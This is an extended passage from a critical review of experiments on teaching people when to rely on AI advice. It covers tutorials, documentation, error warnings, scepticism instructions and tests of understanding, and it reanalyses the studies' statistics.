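Without lessons, people were slightly less accurate with the AI than alone, and took over two seconds longer per photograph. People who had lessons were right on 82.6% of photographs, 5.4 percentage points more than the untaught group (uncorrected 95% interval about 2 to 9 points). This was the only one of six differences from the untaught group that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.042$).

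The lessons also made people almost two seconds faster per photograph than the untaught group, and the evidence for this is at least as strong. If the tutorial lasted five minutes, someone would have to judge about 160 photographs to make up that time.

On these figures, the taught group reached complementary performance, scoring higher than both people alone (78.5%) and the AI alone (79.0%). Its lead over people alone is a little less than twice the standard error, so it is not quite reliable. The result is still one of the better ones for a tutorial in this literature, because the study used a real model and people could not have achieved this score by copying the AI.

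It's less clear how the lessons worked. People pressed the "Use AI" button on 9 more photographs in every 100 and got 5.4 more right. For the extra presses to explain the whole gain, the AI would have to be about 60 percentage points more accurate than the people on those nine photographs, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The lessons may have changed which photographs people used the AI for, or people may have become better at reading blurred images. People may also have followed the AI without pressing the button, since they were instructed not to press it if they had reached the same answer on their own. The paper does not report how often people used the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, so we can't tell whether overreliance or underreliance fell.

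The rules alone probably don't explain so large an effect. Most of the ten descriptions were so broad that they fitted nearly any road photograph. The researchers asked people afterwards how they had decided, and had GPT-4 summarise the answers. The taught group mostly talked about using the AI when visibility was poor or an object was far away, which is common sense and not one of the ten rules. The summary also mentioned road type and the presence of cars, which may come from the lessons.

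Practice is a simpler possible explanation for the taught group's gain. That group had judged at least ten photographs with the answers and seen how the AI performed on each, while the untaught group had no such feedback. Mozannar and colleagues tried to control for this with the rival lessons, which used regions found by the error-clustering method Domino and gave feedback on each example, but no descriptions or recommendations. People given these lessons reached 80.4%, not significantly better than the untaught group. The researchers conclude that the gain from IntegrAI "is not just due to task familiarity".

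But the table of results compares each group only with the untaught one. The test that matters for this claim is between the two kinds of lessons, and it can be estimated from the published figures:

$$\frac{82.6 - 80.4}{\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.4^2}} \approx 1.15$$

The ratio is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and it would need to be about 2 for significance at the 5% level. The trial therefore offers no good evidence that IntegrAI's lessons worked better than the rival's. More than half of the gain (3.2 of the 5.4 points) appeared in a group that had seen no rules.

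Even a reliable difference would not have shown that IntegrAI finds better regions, because the rival lessons also left out the descriptions and recommendations. The trial would have needed a third group, taught Domino's regions in the full lesson format, to separate the effect of the regions from the effect of the format.

### Why the exam lessons may have added nothing

The exam lessons made no detectable difference to accuracy, which was 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Both groups pressed the button about equally often. The taught group was 2.6 seconds faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

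The lessons may still have helped, since the 95% interval for their effect runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. It is also uncertain whether lessons work better for traffic lights than for exam questions, because the estimated effects on the two tasks differ by 6 points, slightly less than twice the standard error of that difference.

Participants may already have learned the main points from the card. One lesson recommended relying on the AI for marketing questions, where the AI was right 92% of the time and people were right 40% of the time. Everyone in the trial had already read that the AI was right 85% of the time on management and marketing. Most of the other regions were also school subjects, and many appeared on the card. The lessons added figures for people's accuracy and some examples, but someone who remembered the card would have learned little more about where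 the AI fails.

Knowing the AI's weakest subjects could not have helped much either. The AI got about 43% of questions right in the three worst subjects on the card, out of 14 subjects in the trial. If people got 53% right in those three, which was their average when working alone, ignoring the AI there would have raised accuracy by 10 points on about a fifth of the questions, or about 2 points overall. The trial was too small to detect a gain of that size, even if the untaught group had not already been ignoring the AI in those subjects.

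Mozannar and colleagues explain the null result differently. They point out that the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, and that its explanations often showed when it was unsure. In one case, it wrote that it couldn't answer because the question did not say which president it meant. Readers would be suspicious of that answer even without a tutorial. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because every group that used the AI saw its explanations. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) discusses the same result and asks whether accuracy was the right thing to measure.

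### Telling people during the task

The system can also show its recommendations while people work. If a case falls into one of the regions, the screen shows whether to use the AI, along with the region's description. Some people saw these recommendations without having had any lessons.

The MIT News article *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* summarises the finding that telling people when to trust the AI without training them made their performance worse. It quotes Mozannar's explanation that recommendations alone seem to confuse people and that people also don't like being told what to do.

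The exam trial gives this claim some support. People with recommendations were right on 69.8% of questions, 5.2 percentage points less than people with only the card, and took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy would be significant as a single test, but not after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.10$). The paper calls the effect "weakly significant".

In the traffic-light trial, people with recommendations scored 4.2 points higher than people with only the card, but this difference wasn't significant either ($p = 0.21$). Still, it equals most of the gain from the lessons, and the two groups' results are too close to show that lessons worked better than recommendations. The paper reports both results, but the summary mentions only the one in which recommendations hurt. Together, the two trials don't show whether recommendations help or hurt.

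The effect may depend on the quality of the recommendation and on what else is on the screen, though no trial tested this directly. GPT-3.5's answers came with an explanation, so people who also got a recommendation had two pieces of advice to read and reconcile. The road photographs came with less text.

Combining lessons with recommendations did not help. In the traffic-light task, the same people, all of whom had taken the lessons, were right on 82.6% of photographs without recommendations and 79.9% with them. They pressed the "Use AI" button on 25.5% of photographs without recommendations and 66.5% with them. The paper doesn't explain this increase, which did not occur in the group that had recommendations without lessons. Perhaps the lessons taught people to take the recommendations seriously. If so, following them brought people's accuracy close to the AI's, and they lost the advantage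 they had when they used their own judgment.

### Different users and newer models

The MIT News article opens with a radiologist who must decide when to trust an AI's reading of an X-ray, and quotes one of the researchers, David Sontag, on how such lessons could become part of doctors' training. Both trials tested the lessons on online workers rather than doctors, using tasks with little at stake, as in most of this research. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies of reliance used lay people or crowd workers. The studies had 309 participants on average, and many used simulated AIs.

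The distinction matters because an online worker who judges ten blurred photographs with feedback may get better at the task itself, which can look like better use of the AI. A radiologist would gain less from such practice, but might know much better when to overrule the AI.

The models have also changed, so a lesson that GPT-3.5 gets only 60% of elementary mathematics questions right is of no use to someone working with a current model. IntegrAI can produce new lessons automatically, but it needs fresh data on how people use the new model.

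*Beyond Predictions* (2025) describes a more recent experiment on telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses. Participants did a classification task with one of four versions of an AI helper, or with no AI. They did ten practice tasks, then 40 that counted towards a bonus. Everyone learned after each decision whether it was correct, so people could discover the AI's weaknesses from experience as well as from what it told them.

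All groups had the same number of practice tasks with feedback, so this design avoids one weakness of the traffic-light trial but can't show what effect the practice had. Only the people with an AI helper were randomly assigned to one of its four versions. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than those among the four versions.

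## Randomised trials of documentation, practice, warnings and general lessons about AI

Most lessons in the trials so far mixed statements about the AI with practice on cases, so it is hard to know which people learned from. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about an AI with practising alongside it.

The 60 participants were students and staff at a university, and nearly all had played video games regularly at some point. Each controlled one aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission, while an AI teammate, a program that followed fixed rules, controlled another. Together they had four minutes to find out which targets on a map were hostile and identify those targets' weapons, which meant flying within range and risking damage. Participants could let the AI set its own priorities, set them for it, or steer it point by point.

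The researchers divided people into three groups of 20, balanced for things like gaming experience and age. One group read a six-page document about how the AI chose its targets and routes and its strengths and weaknesses. Another flew a practice round with the AI. The third group did neither. Everyone learned the commands, and the first and third groups flew a practice round alone. All three groups then flew four rounds with the AI.

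| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1275 | 236 |
| Reading | 1287 | 140 |
| Practice with the AI | 1295 | 253 |

The averages did not differ significantly, but the groups were small. If the standard deviations describe differences between people, the 95% interval for the effect of practice runs from a loss of about 130 points to a gain of about 170, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of a tenth of the score.

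Preparation changed how people played. The AI's aircraft withstood weapons better than the person's, so it made sense to send the AI to identify weapons. Both prepared groups gave that order more often than the unprepared group ($p = 0.021$). Strategies differed most in the first two rounds, and the unprepared group began sending the AI in later rounds. People who prepared by reading adopted the strategy fastest, although eight of them said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

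Reading also made people cautious. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the AI and kept their own aircraft undamaged, which typically earned about 1,300 points (600 for identifying the targets and 700 for full health). To score much higher, a team had to identify everything before time ran out and collect 15 points for each second left. The AI couldn't identify all the weapons in time alone, so the person had to take some of the risk. The best players earned both the health and time bonuses, but many others lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early. Caution therefore kept readers from the highest scores and probably from some of the lowest. Their scores varied less than those of the other groups, though not significantly ($p = 0.18$).

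Readers also steered the AI point by point more often than the others did, and they let it set its own priorities less often. People who had practised had been able to try the automatic mode when nothing was at stake. Eight of them called it effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Those who had practised also reported more effort and frustration during the mission.

### Reading and practice compared with guidelines and examples

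The document is a reasonable proxy for a guideline-based tutorial because it states general rules in words. However, it is much longer than the page of hotel guidelines and includes two formulas that most participants found too complicated to use during play.

The practice round is a poorer substitute for an example-driven tutorial, because nobody had selected its situations and participants got no correct answers or explanation of what the AI had done. Someone could finish the round without noticing that the AI's aircraft withstood weapons well, which the document stated. In interviews, nine people who had read the document said that knowing the AI's strengths and weaknesses had been valuable, compared with four in the other two groups combined. The study is better evidence on the difference between telling people something and leaving them to discover it than on the difference between rules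 and worked examples.

The mission also differs from the tasks in the earlier trials because the AI gave no recommendations that could be right or wrong. Preparation could change who did which job, but the study can't show whether it made people better at telling good advice from bad. On a three-question quiz about what the AI would do in a given situation, readers and people who had practised got about 1.8 questions right and the unprepared group got 1.5 ($p = 0.37$). The unprepared group had flown four rounds with the AI by then, so it had plenty of practice too.

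Bowers and colleagues sensibly recommend combining documentation with practice, but none of their groups received both. In the hotel experiments, the tutorial that combined guidelines and examples was not detectably better than either one alone.

### Short descriptions of where a model fails

Documentation can be much shorter than six pages. Cabrera and colleagues tested single-sentence descriptions of how accurate an AI was on a certain type of case or which two categories it tended to confuse. They recruited 225 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: judging hotel reviews, classifying satellite photographs and identifying birds. In each task, they randomly assigned 25 people to work alone, 25 with an AI, and 25 with the AI and the descriptions.

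The AI was simulated. Participants read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases they saw. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right and 3 of 10 cases from two groups where it was weak. In the third condition, a description appeared next to each of those ten cases while participants were deciding. Unlike people who have taken a tutorial, they didn't have to remember the descriptions or work out when they applied.

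People who had the AI and the descriptions scored about 14 percentage points higher on the reviews than people working alone (95% interval 6 to 22), and about 8 points higher on the birds (0 to 16). The difference on the satellite photographs was not significant. People working alone were right on about 90% of those, so an AI that was right on 73% could not help them much.

These differences include the benefit of having an AI. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, which was not significant for overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

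The hotel result is surprising because the descriptions should have been easy to use. If the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, someone who always picks the opposite answer will be right on 80% of them. Reversing the AI's answer on all ten weak cases and following it on the other 20 would have given a score of 7 + 19 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants scored about 70%, slightly less than the 73% they would have got by always following the AI. On the weak cases, they did no better than people without descriptions.

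Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. They may have been reluctant to go against the AI when they had no view of their own about the review. They may also not have worked out that the opposite answer was more likely to be right. A tutorial could tell people to choose the opposite answer, a conclusion the descriptions left to the reader.

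The description helped more with red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, where the simulated AI was right on only one in five photographs. People could tell the two species apart without help, but they did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people working alone. They were no less accurate on the ordinary cases than people who had the AI without descriptions, so they hadn't simply stopped using it. This is good evidence that a sentence about a model's weakness can help people reject wrong advice, though in this case they could recognise the mistake from the photograph once they had a reason to look. The groups did not differ significantly on a second pair of similar birds, two kinds of wren.

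Cabrera and colleagues also argue that the descriptions made people rely more on the AI on other cases, perhaps because it seemed more dependable once people knew its failures were confined to a few types of case. On ordinary hotel reviews, people with descriptions beat unaided people by about 20 points, and people with the AI alone beat them by about 14. This fits the argument, but the difference between having the descriptions and having the AI alone was not significant. If the increase in reliance is real, it would be useful, because the AI was right on 95% of those reviews.

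People may also need time to benefit from a description. In the hotel task, the group with descriptions started about as accurate as the group with only the AI, then improved by 0.6 points per review, or about 18 points over the session. They saw a description next to a third of the reviews, so a tutorial that showed the same description once, before the first case, might well achieve less. Mozannar and colleagues put such descriptions in the tutorial lessons they built from discovered regions, but the lessons also included so much practice that the descriptions' separate effect is unknown.

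### General lessons about AI and machine learning

A description of one model's weak spot may be wrong for the next version. General knowledge about AI stays useful for longer, but learners have to work out how it applies to each case.

Pinski, Adam and Benlian (2023), in *AI Knowledge*, gave a randomly chosen group of their 111 participants a lesson in general knowledge about AI. All participants then chose which tasks to delegate to an AI and which to do themselves. Those who had the lesson made choices that more closely matched their own assessment of whether a task suited a person or an AI. People with a closer match also performed better. This second finding is weaker evidence because the match was not randomly assigned, and people who judge tasks well have more to gain from acting on their judgment.

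The lesson seems to have helped people act on their own assessments of whether a task suits the AI, which improves decisions only to the extent that those assessments are correct. Someone might consistently delegate a task because they wrongly believe it suits the AI. The lesson also lowered people's intention to use AI in the future, so part of what they learned may have been a general wariness.

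In a 2022 experiment, Chiang and Yin taught laypeople about the limits of machine learning. One limit is that a model can be much less reliable on data unlike its training data. For example, a model trained on reviews of city hotels may do badly on reviews of campsites, and measuring its accuracy on city hotels would not reveal this. They varied whether people had a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the specific model people would use. They then measured how much people relied on the model for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data.

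The interactive tutorial on the particular model led people who were good at the task to rely less on the model in situations where they could outperform it. None of the tutorials affected the reliance of people who were poor at the task. This is closer to an improvement in judgment than a general drop in reliance would be, but it appeared in only one subgroup with one kind of tutorial, so the study needs repeating. The result is consistent with the woodpecker case, since learning that a model may be wrong mainly helps people who can find the right answer another way.

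### Feedback on the learner's own skill

People can misjudge their own skill as well as the AI's. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) links overreliance to a mistaken view of the AI's competence and underreliance to a mistaken view of one's own. People who are bad at a task often overrate their ability at it, which is called the Dunning–Kruger effect.

In 2023, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested a tutorial meant to correct such misjudgments. Their 249 participants answered logical reasoning questions with help from an AI. People who overrated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. The tutorial helped participants judge themselves more accurately, but its effect on reliance depended on which way they had been wrong:

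- **People who had overrated themselves** relied on the AI more appropriately after the tutorial.
- **People who had underrated themselves** may have relied on it less appropriately.

A tutorial could produce this pattern without making anyone better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the AI is right in 65 of the 100 cases where it disagrees with the user. A user who overrates herself accepts the AI's answer in a random 20 of these cases. She is right in 13 of those and in 28 of the 80 where she keeps her own answer, or 41 in total. A user who underrates himself accepts the AI's answer in a random 80 cases and is right in 59 of the 100. If the tutorial persuades both users that they are about as good as the AI, and each then accepts its answer in a random 50 cases, both will get 50 right, nine more than before for her and nine fewer for him.

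In this example, neither user has learned anything about which answers to doubt. The feedback moved both towards the same level of reliance, which helped only the one who had relied on the AI too little. The actual participants may have learned more, but showing it would take separate figures for right and wrong advice.

The example also suggests a problem with giving everyone the same feedback. A person who is told "you are better at this than you thought" may start to overrule an AI that is still better than they are. It would be safer to tell people how they compare with the AI, preferably on different kinds of cases.

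### A warning that the AI makes mistakes

The simplest lesson is a single sentence saying that the AI can be wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such sentences in three preregistered experiments with a simulated AI. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. In one version of the instructions, the patient had the disease if most of the cells were dark. Each participant judged 60 pictures with the AI's recommendation, then 25 more without it.

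The AI was right on 50 of the 60 pictures. The ten it got wrong were all of one type, for example all those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often people misjudged pictures of that type:

| Experiment and message | With the AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
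| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning said that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make erroneous recommendations.

In Experiment 1, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made the fewest mistakes. The only significant difference between groups was that they made fewer mistakes than the group given no information, in the second half of the assisted pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to state the error rate than the accuracy, though both give the same information. This remains unproven, because the groups that read the two wordings did not differ significantly.

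Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong was not enough to stop people from accepting many of its mistakes. When participants estimated the AI's error rate at the end, the group given no information came closest, with an average estimate of 22% against a true rate of 17%, but it also followed the wrong advice most often.

Experiment 2 tested the general warning on 198 people and found a clear effect ($p = 0.005$). Experiment 3 repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI throughout. This time, warned and unwarned people made about the same number of mistakes while the AI was advising them, and both groups made far more than people who never had the AI.

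Vicente and Matute still see a benefit from the warning in Experiment 3, after the AI was switched off. Unwarned people then made significantly more mistakes than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not. However, the comparison that tests the warning is between the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly.

The second and third experiments are compatible, though their results look contradictory. The warning reduced mistakes on the misleading pictures by about 12 points in one and 3 in the other, but both estimates are imprecise. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 16. A general warning probably helps somewhat in this task but leaves most of the problem in place.

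This task was too easy to show whether the warning made people better at telling good advice from bad. In Experiment 3, people without the AI were right on about 97% of the pictures, compared with 83% for the AI, so someone who ignored the AI completely would have done very well. Warned people made about as few mistakes as the others on the pictures where the AI was right, but any drop in reliance would have looked like good judgment in this task. In the hotel task, where the model was far better than the people, the same drop would have lowered their scores.

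Warnings had mixed results in earlier studies. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study in which Vered and others told participants about an AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could contradict its advice. Participants still followed its wrong recommendations.

### An instruction to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used harder tasks, where ignoring the AI was a bad strategy. The 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, or decided whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They judged 216 pictures alone in the first session and 216 with a simulated AI in the second, at least a day later.

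Before the second session, all participants read that the AI was very good at the task but could still make errors. A randomly chosen group also read that the AI's errors can be obvious to people and that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones. They were advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding an instruction to be sceptical when people have already been told that the AI can make errors.

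The simulated AI started at about 90% accuracy. In the middle of the session, its accuracy fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90%. Scepticism should be most useful during that drop.

The researchers measured performance with $d'$, which shows how well a person separates two categories, whatever their tendency to prefer one answer. Zero means guessing, and higher is better. They calculated how much each person's $d'$ changed between the two sessions, separately for pictures with right and wrong advice:

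| Change in $d'$ from working alone | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Pictures with correct advice | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Pictures with wrong advice | −0.64 | −0.68 |

People told to be sceptical benefited slightly less from correct advice. The difference was only a point or two of accuracy, though its 95% interval excluded zero. They may also have suffered slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference was even smaller and could easily be due to chance. People accepted the AI's answer on 77% of pictures when told to be sceptical and on 78% when not, so the instruction barely changed their behaviour.

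The expected benefit appeared in one of the four versions of the experiment, the shapes task in the laboratory. The sceptical group did worse in the online version of the same task, so there is little reason to attribute the laboratory result to the shapes task itself.

According to the published counts, participants accepted 19,288 correct recommendations and rejected 3,147 wrong ones, out of 28,296 decisions. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation meant choosing the right answer. Participants were therefore right 79.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% for the AI alone. On average, they did much better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

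Participants' reported trust dipped when the AI's accuracy fell, whichever instruction they had read, so they had noticed that something was wrong. But the instruction did not identify any type of picture on which the AI was weak, so cautious participants had no better way than anyone else to decide which answers to reject.

Peters and Scharlau relate their results to the similar disclaimers that many chatbots built on language models now carry. The comparison is loose, because the AI in these experiments gave a one-word label, while a chatbot answers in fluent prose, often with reasons. Reasons may help users notice a mistake, but they can also make users too confident. A study by He found that letting people ask an AI about its reasons in conversation can make them feel that they understand it better than they do, which can lead to overreliance. A general disclaimer that the chatbot can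 make mistakes doesn't identify which answers such a user should check.

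## Tests of understanding apart from task accuracy

Instead of inferring what people know about an AI from their final scores, researchers can test it directly, usually in one of four ways:

| What people have to do | Example from the hotel task | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | "Will the model call this review fake?" | People who are good at the task do well if the model is usually right |
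| Predict whether the model will be right | "Will the model judge this review correctly?" | If the model is accurate, always answering "yes" scores well |
| State the model's pattern in words | "On which reviews does the model fail?" | People may know a rule but not recognise the cases it covers, or recognise cases they can't describe |
| Rate their own understanding | "How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7?" | People may feel sure and be wrong |

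The linear hotel model was right on 86.3% of reviews. Someone who could spot every fake review but knew nothing about the model would therefore correctly predict 86.3% of its outputs. Someone who always expected the model to be right would get the same score on the second test without reading any reviews. Experimenters can lower both scores to 50% by choosing test cases so that the model is wrong on half of them, although people then see far more errors than they would in practice.

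Stating a rule is no guarantee of using it, as Mozannar and colleagues found with the rules that learners wrote in 2021.

### Practice helps people predict a model more than explanations do

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested how well 280 Mechanical Turk workers could predict the behavior of a model that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 photographs, and predicted either whether the model would be right or exactly what it would answer. After each of the first 50 predictions, some workers saw what the model had done. Nobody got feedback on the last 50, which were the test.

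| What workers predicted | Without feedback | With feedback | A simple strategy, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would be right | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always say "right") |
| The model's exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (always give its most common answer to that question) |

Practice could reveal patterns in the model's answers. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed, and when asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the picture's main colour. Workers who had feedback did much better than the simple strategies, so they had learned more than the model's most common answer.

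Some workers also saw an explanation, either a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers or one of two kinds of heatmap showing which parts of the photograph had influenced the model. None of the explanations made a significant difference, with or without feedback. The bar chart may have contained too little information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from the five confidence values, and it was right only 61.4% of the time, about as often as people without feedback. A network given the values for all 1,000 possible answers was right 81% of the time.

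Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made a comparison that the hotel experiments lacked, between examples with explanations and the same examples without them. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both tests used equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong. The forward test had four steps:

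1. Participants study 16 examples with the correct answers and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output on new cases without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the model's output on the same new cases again.

In the counterfactual test, participants see a case and the model's output, then predict what the model would output if the case were changed. For example, the model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Participants had to predict whether it would still do so if the review began "Mostly just bothers, but looks". The correct answer was yes. Before the explanations, three of six answers were correct, and with two of the explanation methods, five of six were.

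The study tested five kinds of explanation and analysed the results by type of data and by type of test, which gives 20 comparisons. Two showed a significant improvement. LIME's feature weights raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points (95% interval about 2 to 20), and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 10 points (about 1 to 18). Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, so neither finding is very secure. Most of the intervals extend about 10 points either way, so the study could also have missed useful effects.

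Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. But participants also saw the same cases a second time, and nobody repeated the steps without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains, which were already small. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had noticed in the examples, as people had in the hotel study.

Neither study measured whether better predictions led to better decisions. Their results support the suspicion that much of what users learned in the hotel tutorials came from practice with answers, not from the highlights.

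### Feeling sure without knowing much

Ratings of understanding are easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 reliance studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some subjective measure alongside objective ones. In Hase and Bansal's study, people rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points, so it was unclear from the ratings which explanations helped.

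*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens to such ratings when people have to use their knowledge. The study used a model that estimated the risk that a borrower would default on a loan. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with colours that showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. The researchers supervised 40 participants by video call, while another 107, recruited online, worked unsupervised.

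| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After seeing explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the model better. But on average, supervised participants answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and unsupervised participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. By the end, the unsupervised group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations.

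People had learned something, since their wrong answers were also closer to the model's estimates than guesses would have been. We can't tell whether they learned it from the explanations, because nobody took the test without them. The study does show that people can feel they understand a model when they can barely predict its estimates. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have found the same overconfidence about how bicycles and tides work.

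Describing the model significantly lowered ratings among supervised participants but not among the others, who spent less time on the task. A tutorial could ask learners to describe the model so that they notice gaps in their knowledge, though this may work only if they make an effort.

An explanation can also feel clear because people don't notice what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest when they understood the stated information well, even if they misunderstood what the explanations left unspecified. By contrast, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which explanations improved people's measured understanding without significantly changing how well they thought they understood. Designers therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount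 from everyone's self-rating.

### Which failure patterns are worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham and colleagues (2025) used a prediction test to evaluate the lessons that had made no detectable difference to accuracy on exam questions. They considered three possible reasons for that result: the model may have had no failure patterns worth teaching, the method for finding such patterns may have missed them, or accuracy may have been the wrong thing to measure.

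A failure pattern is a description in words of a group of cases on which the AI is often wrong. To decide whether a pattern is worth a learner's time, Stringham and colleagues use two numbers. For a group $G$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } G}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } G}{\text{right answers in } G}$$

Suppose an AI makes 200 errors on a test, and 30 of them fall in a group of 60 cases. The group's coverage is 30/200, or 15%. The AI was right on the other 30 cases in the group, so the error ratio is 30/30, or 1.

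A pattern with low coverage comes up too rarely to matter much, and one with a low error ratio discourages people from relying on answers that are mostly right. A broad description such as "complex problem solving" might have high coverage, but it would also include many questions that the AI answers correctly.

The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the AI was wrong in at least a third of cases. They looked for such groups in the exam questions, which have subject labels, and in 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they require.

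| Questions | Model | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 37.6% |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |
| Exam questions, mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 5 | 100% |
| Exam questions, health | GPT-3.5 | 2 | 36.7% |

So there were patterns to teach. But even someone who remembered all five of GPT-3.5's patterns would have had no warning of 62% of its errors on school mathematics. The 100% for exam mathematics is less useful than it looks, because every mathematics subject qualified, so a learner could replace the five patterns with "don't use it for mathematics".

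### Finding the patterns automatically

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automatic methods could find these known patterns:

- **Direct prompting** gives GPT-4o the questions that the AI got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- **D5** also gives it the questions that the AI got right, and asks for the differences.
- **IntegrAI** is the region-finding method behind the earlier exam lessons.
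- **Mapper graphs** divide the questions into overlapping clusters, merge neighbouring clusters that contain many errors, and have GPT-4o describe the result.

Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a person's, though the researchers checked this only for direct prompting. They considered descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to be useful in most cases, while those rated 3 often left out something important.

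The published scores cover five models on school mathematics and GPT-3.5 on the two sets of exam questions. Averaging them gives:

| Method | Average match | Average without exam mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| D5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| IntegrAI | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mapper graphs (no result for GPT-4o) | 3.2 | 3.0 |

The second column is the fairer comparison because it leaves out exam mathematics. Every subject in that set was a failure pattern, so a method could score well just by listing the questions' topics. Direct prompting and mapper graphs got their highest scores on it, 4.5 each, and neither reached 4 on any other set. Without exam mathematics, direct prompting has a small lead over the other three methods, which are level.

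IntegrAI described one region as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning. The closest known pattern was abstract algebra, and the match scored 3. Someone who read IntegrAI's description would have little idea which questions to avoid. Stringham and colleagues suggest that such vagueness may explain why the exam lessons failed. Their test doesn't penalize a method for adding patterns that don't exist, though such patterns could mislead learners just as badly.

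### A before-and-after test with 20 people

To test the third possible reason, Stringham and colleagues reused the exam questions and the descriptions from the earlier lessons. They first tried six crowd workers, but were confident in only two workers' understanding of the task. They then recruited 20 people they could instruct more easily, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends.

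For each of 20 questions, participants chose "use the AI", "don't use the AI" or "uncertain", without having to answer the question. They then learned descriptions of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and went through the same 20 questions again.

Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher the second time. The improvement was statistically significant ($p = 0.0009$) and large by the usual standard (Cohen's $d = 0.88$). People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, and the others gained 11.

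These numbers overstate what people learned about the AI. No group took the test twice without the lessons. More importantly, the test marked people's choices against rules taught in the lessons, so in the first round participants lost marks for breaking rules they had never seen.

The problem is clearest on five questions that matched none of the descriptions. The expected answer was "uncertain", and the share of correct choices rose from 0% to 63%. If these were five of the 20 questions, as the reported total of 800 answers implies, they alone added about 16 points to the average score:

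$$\frac{5}{20} \times 63 \approx 16$$

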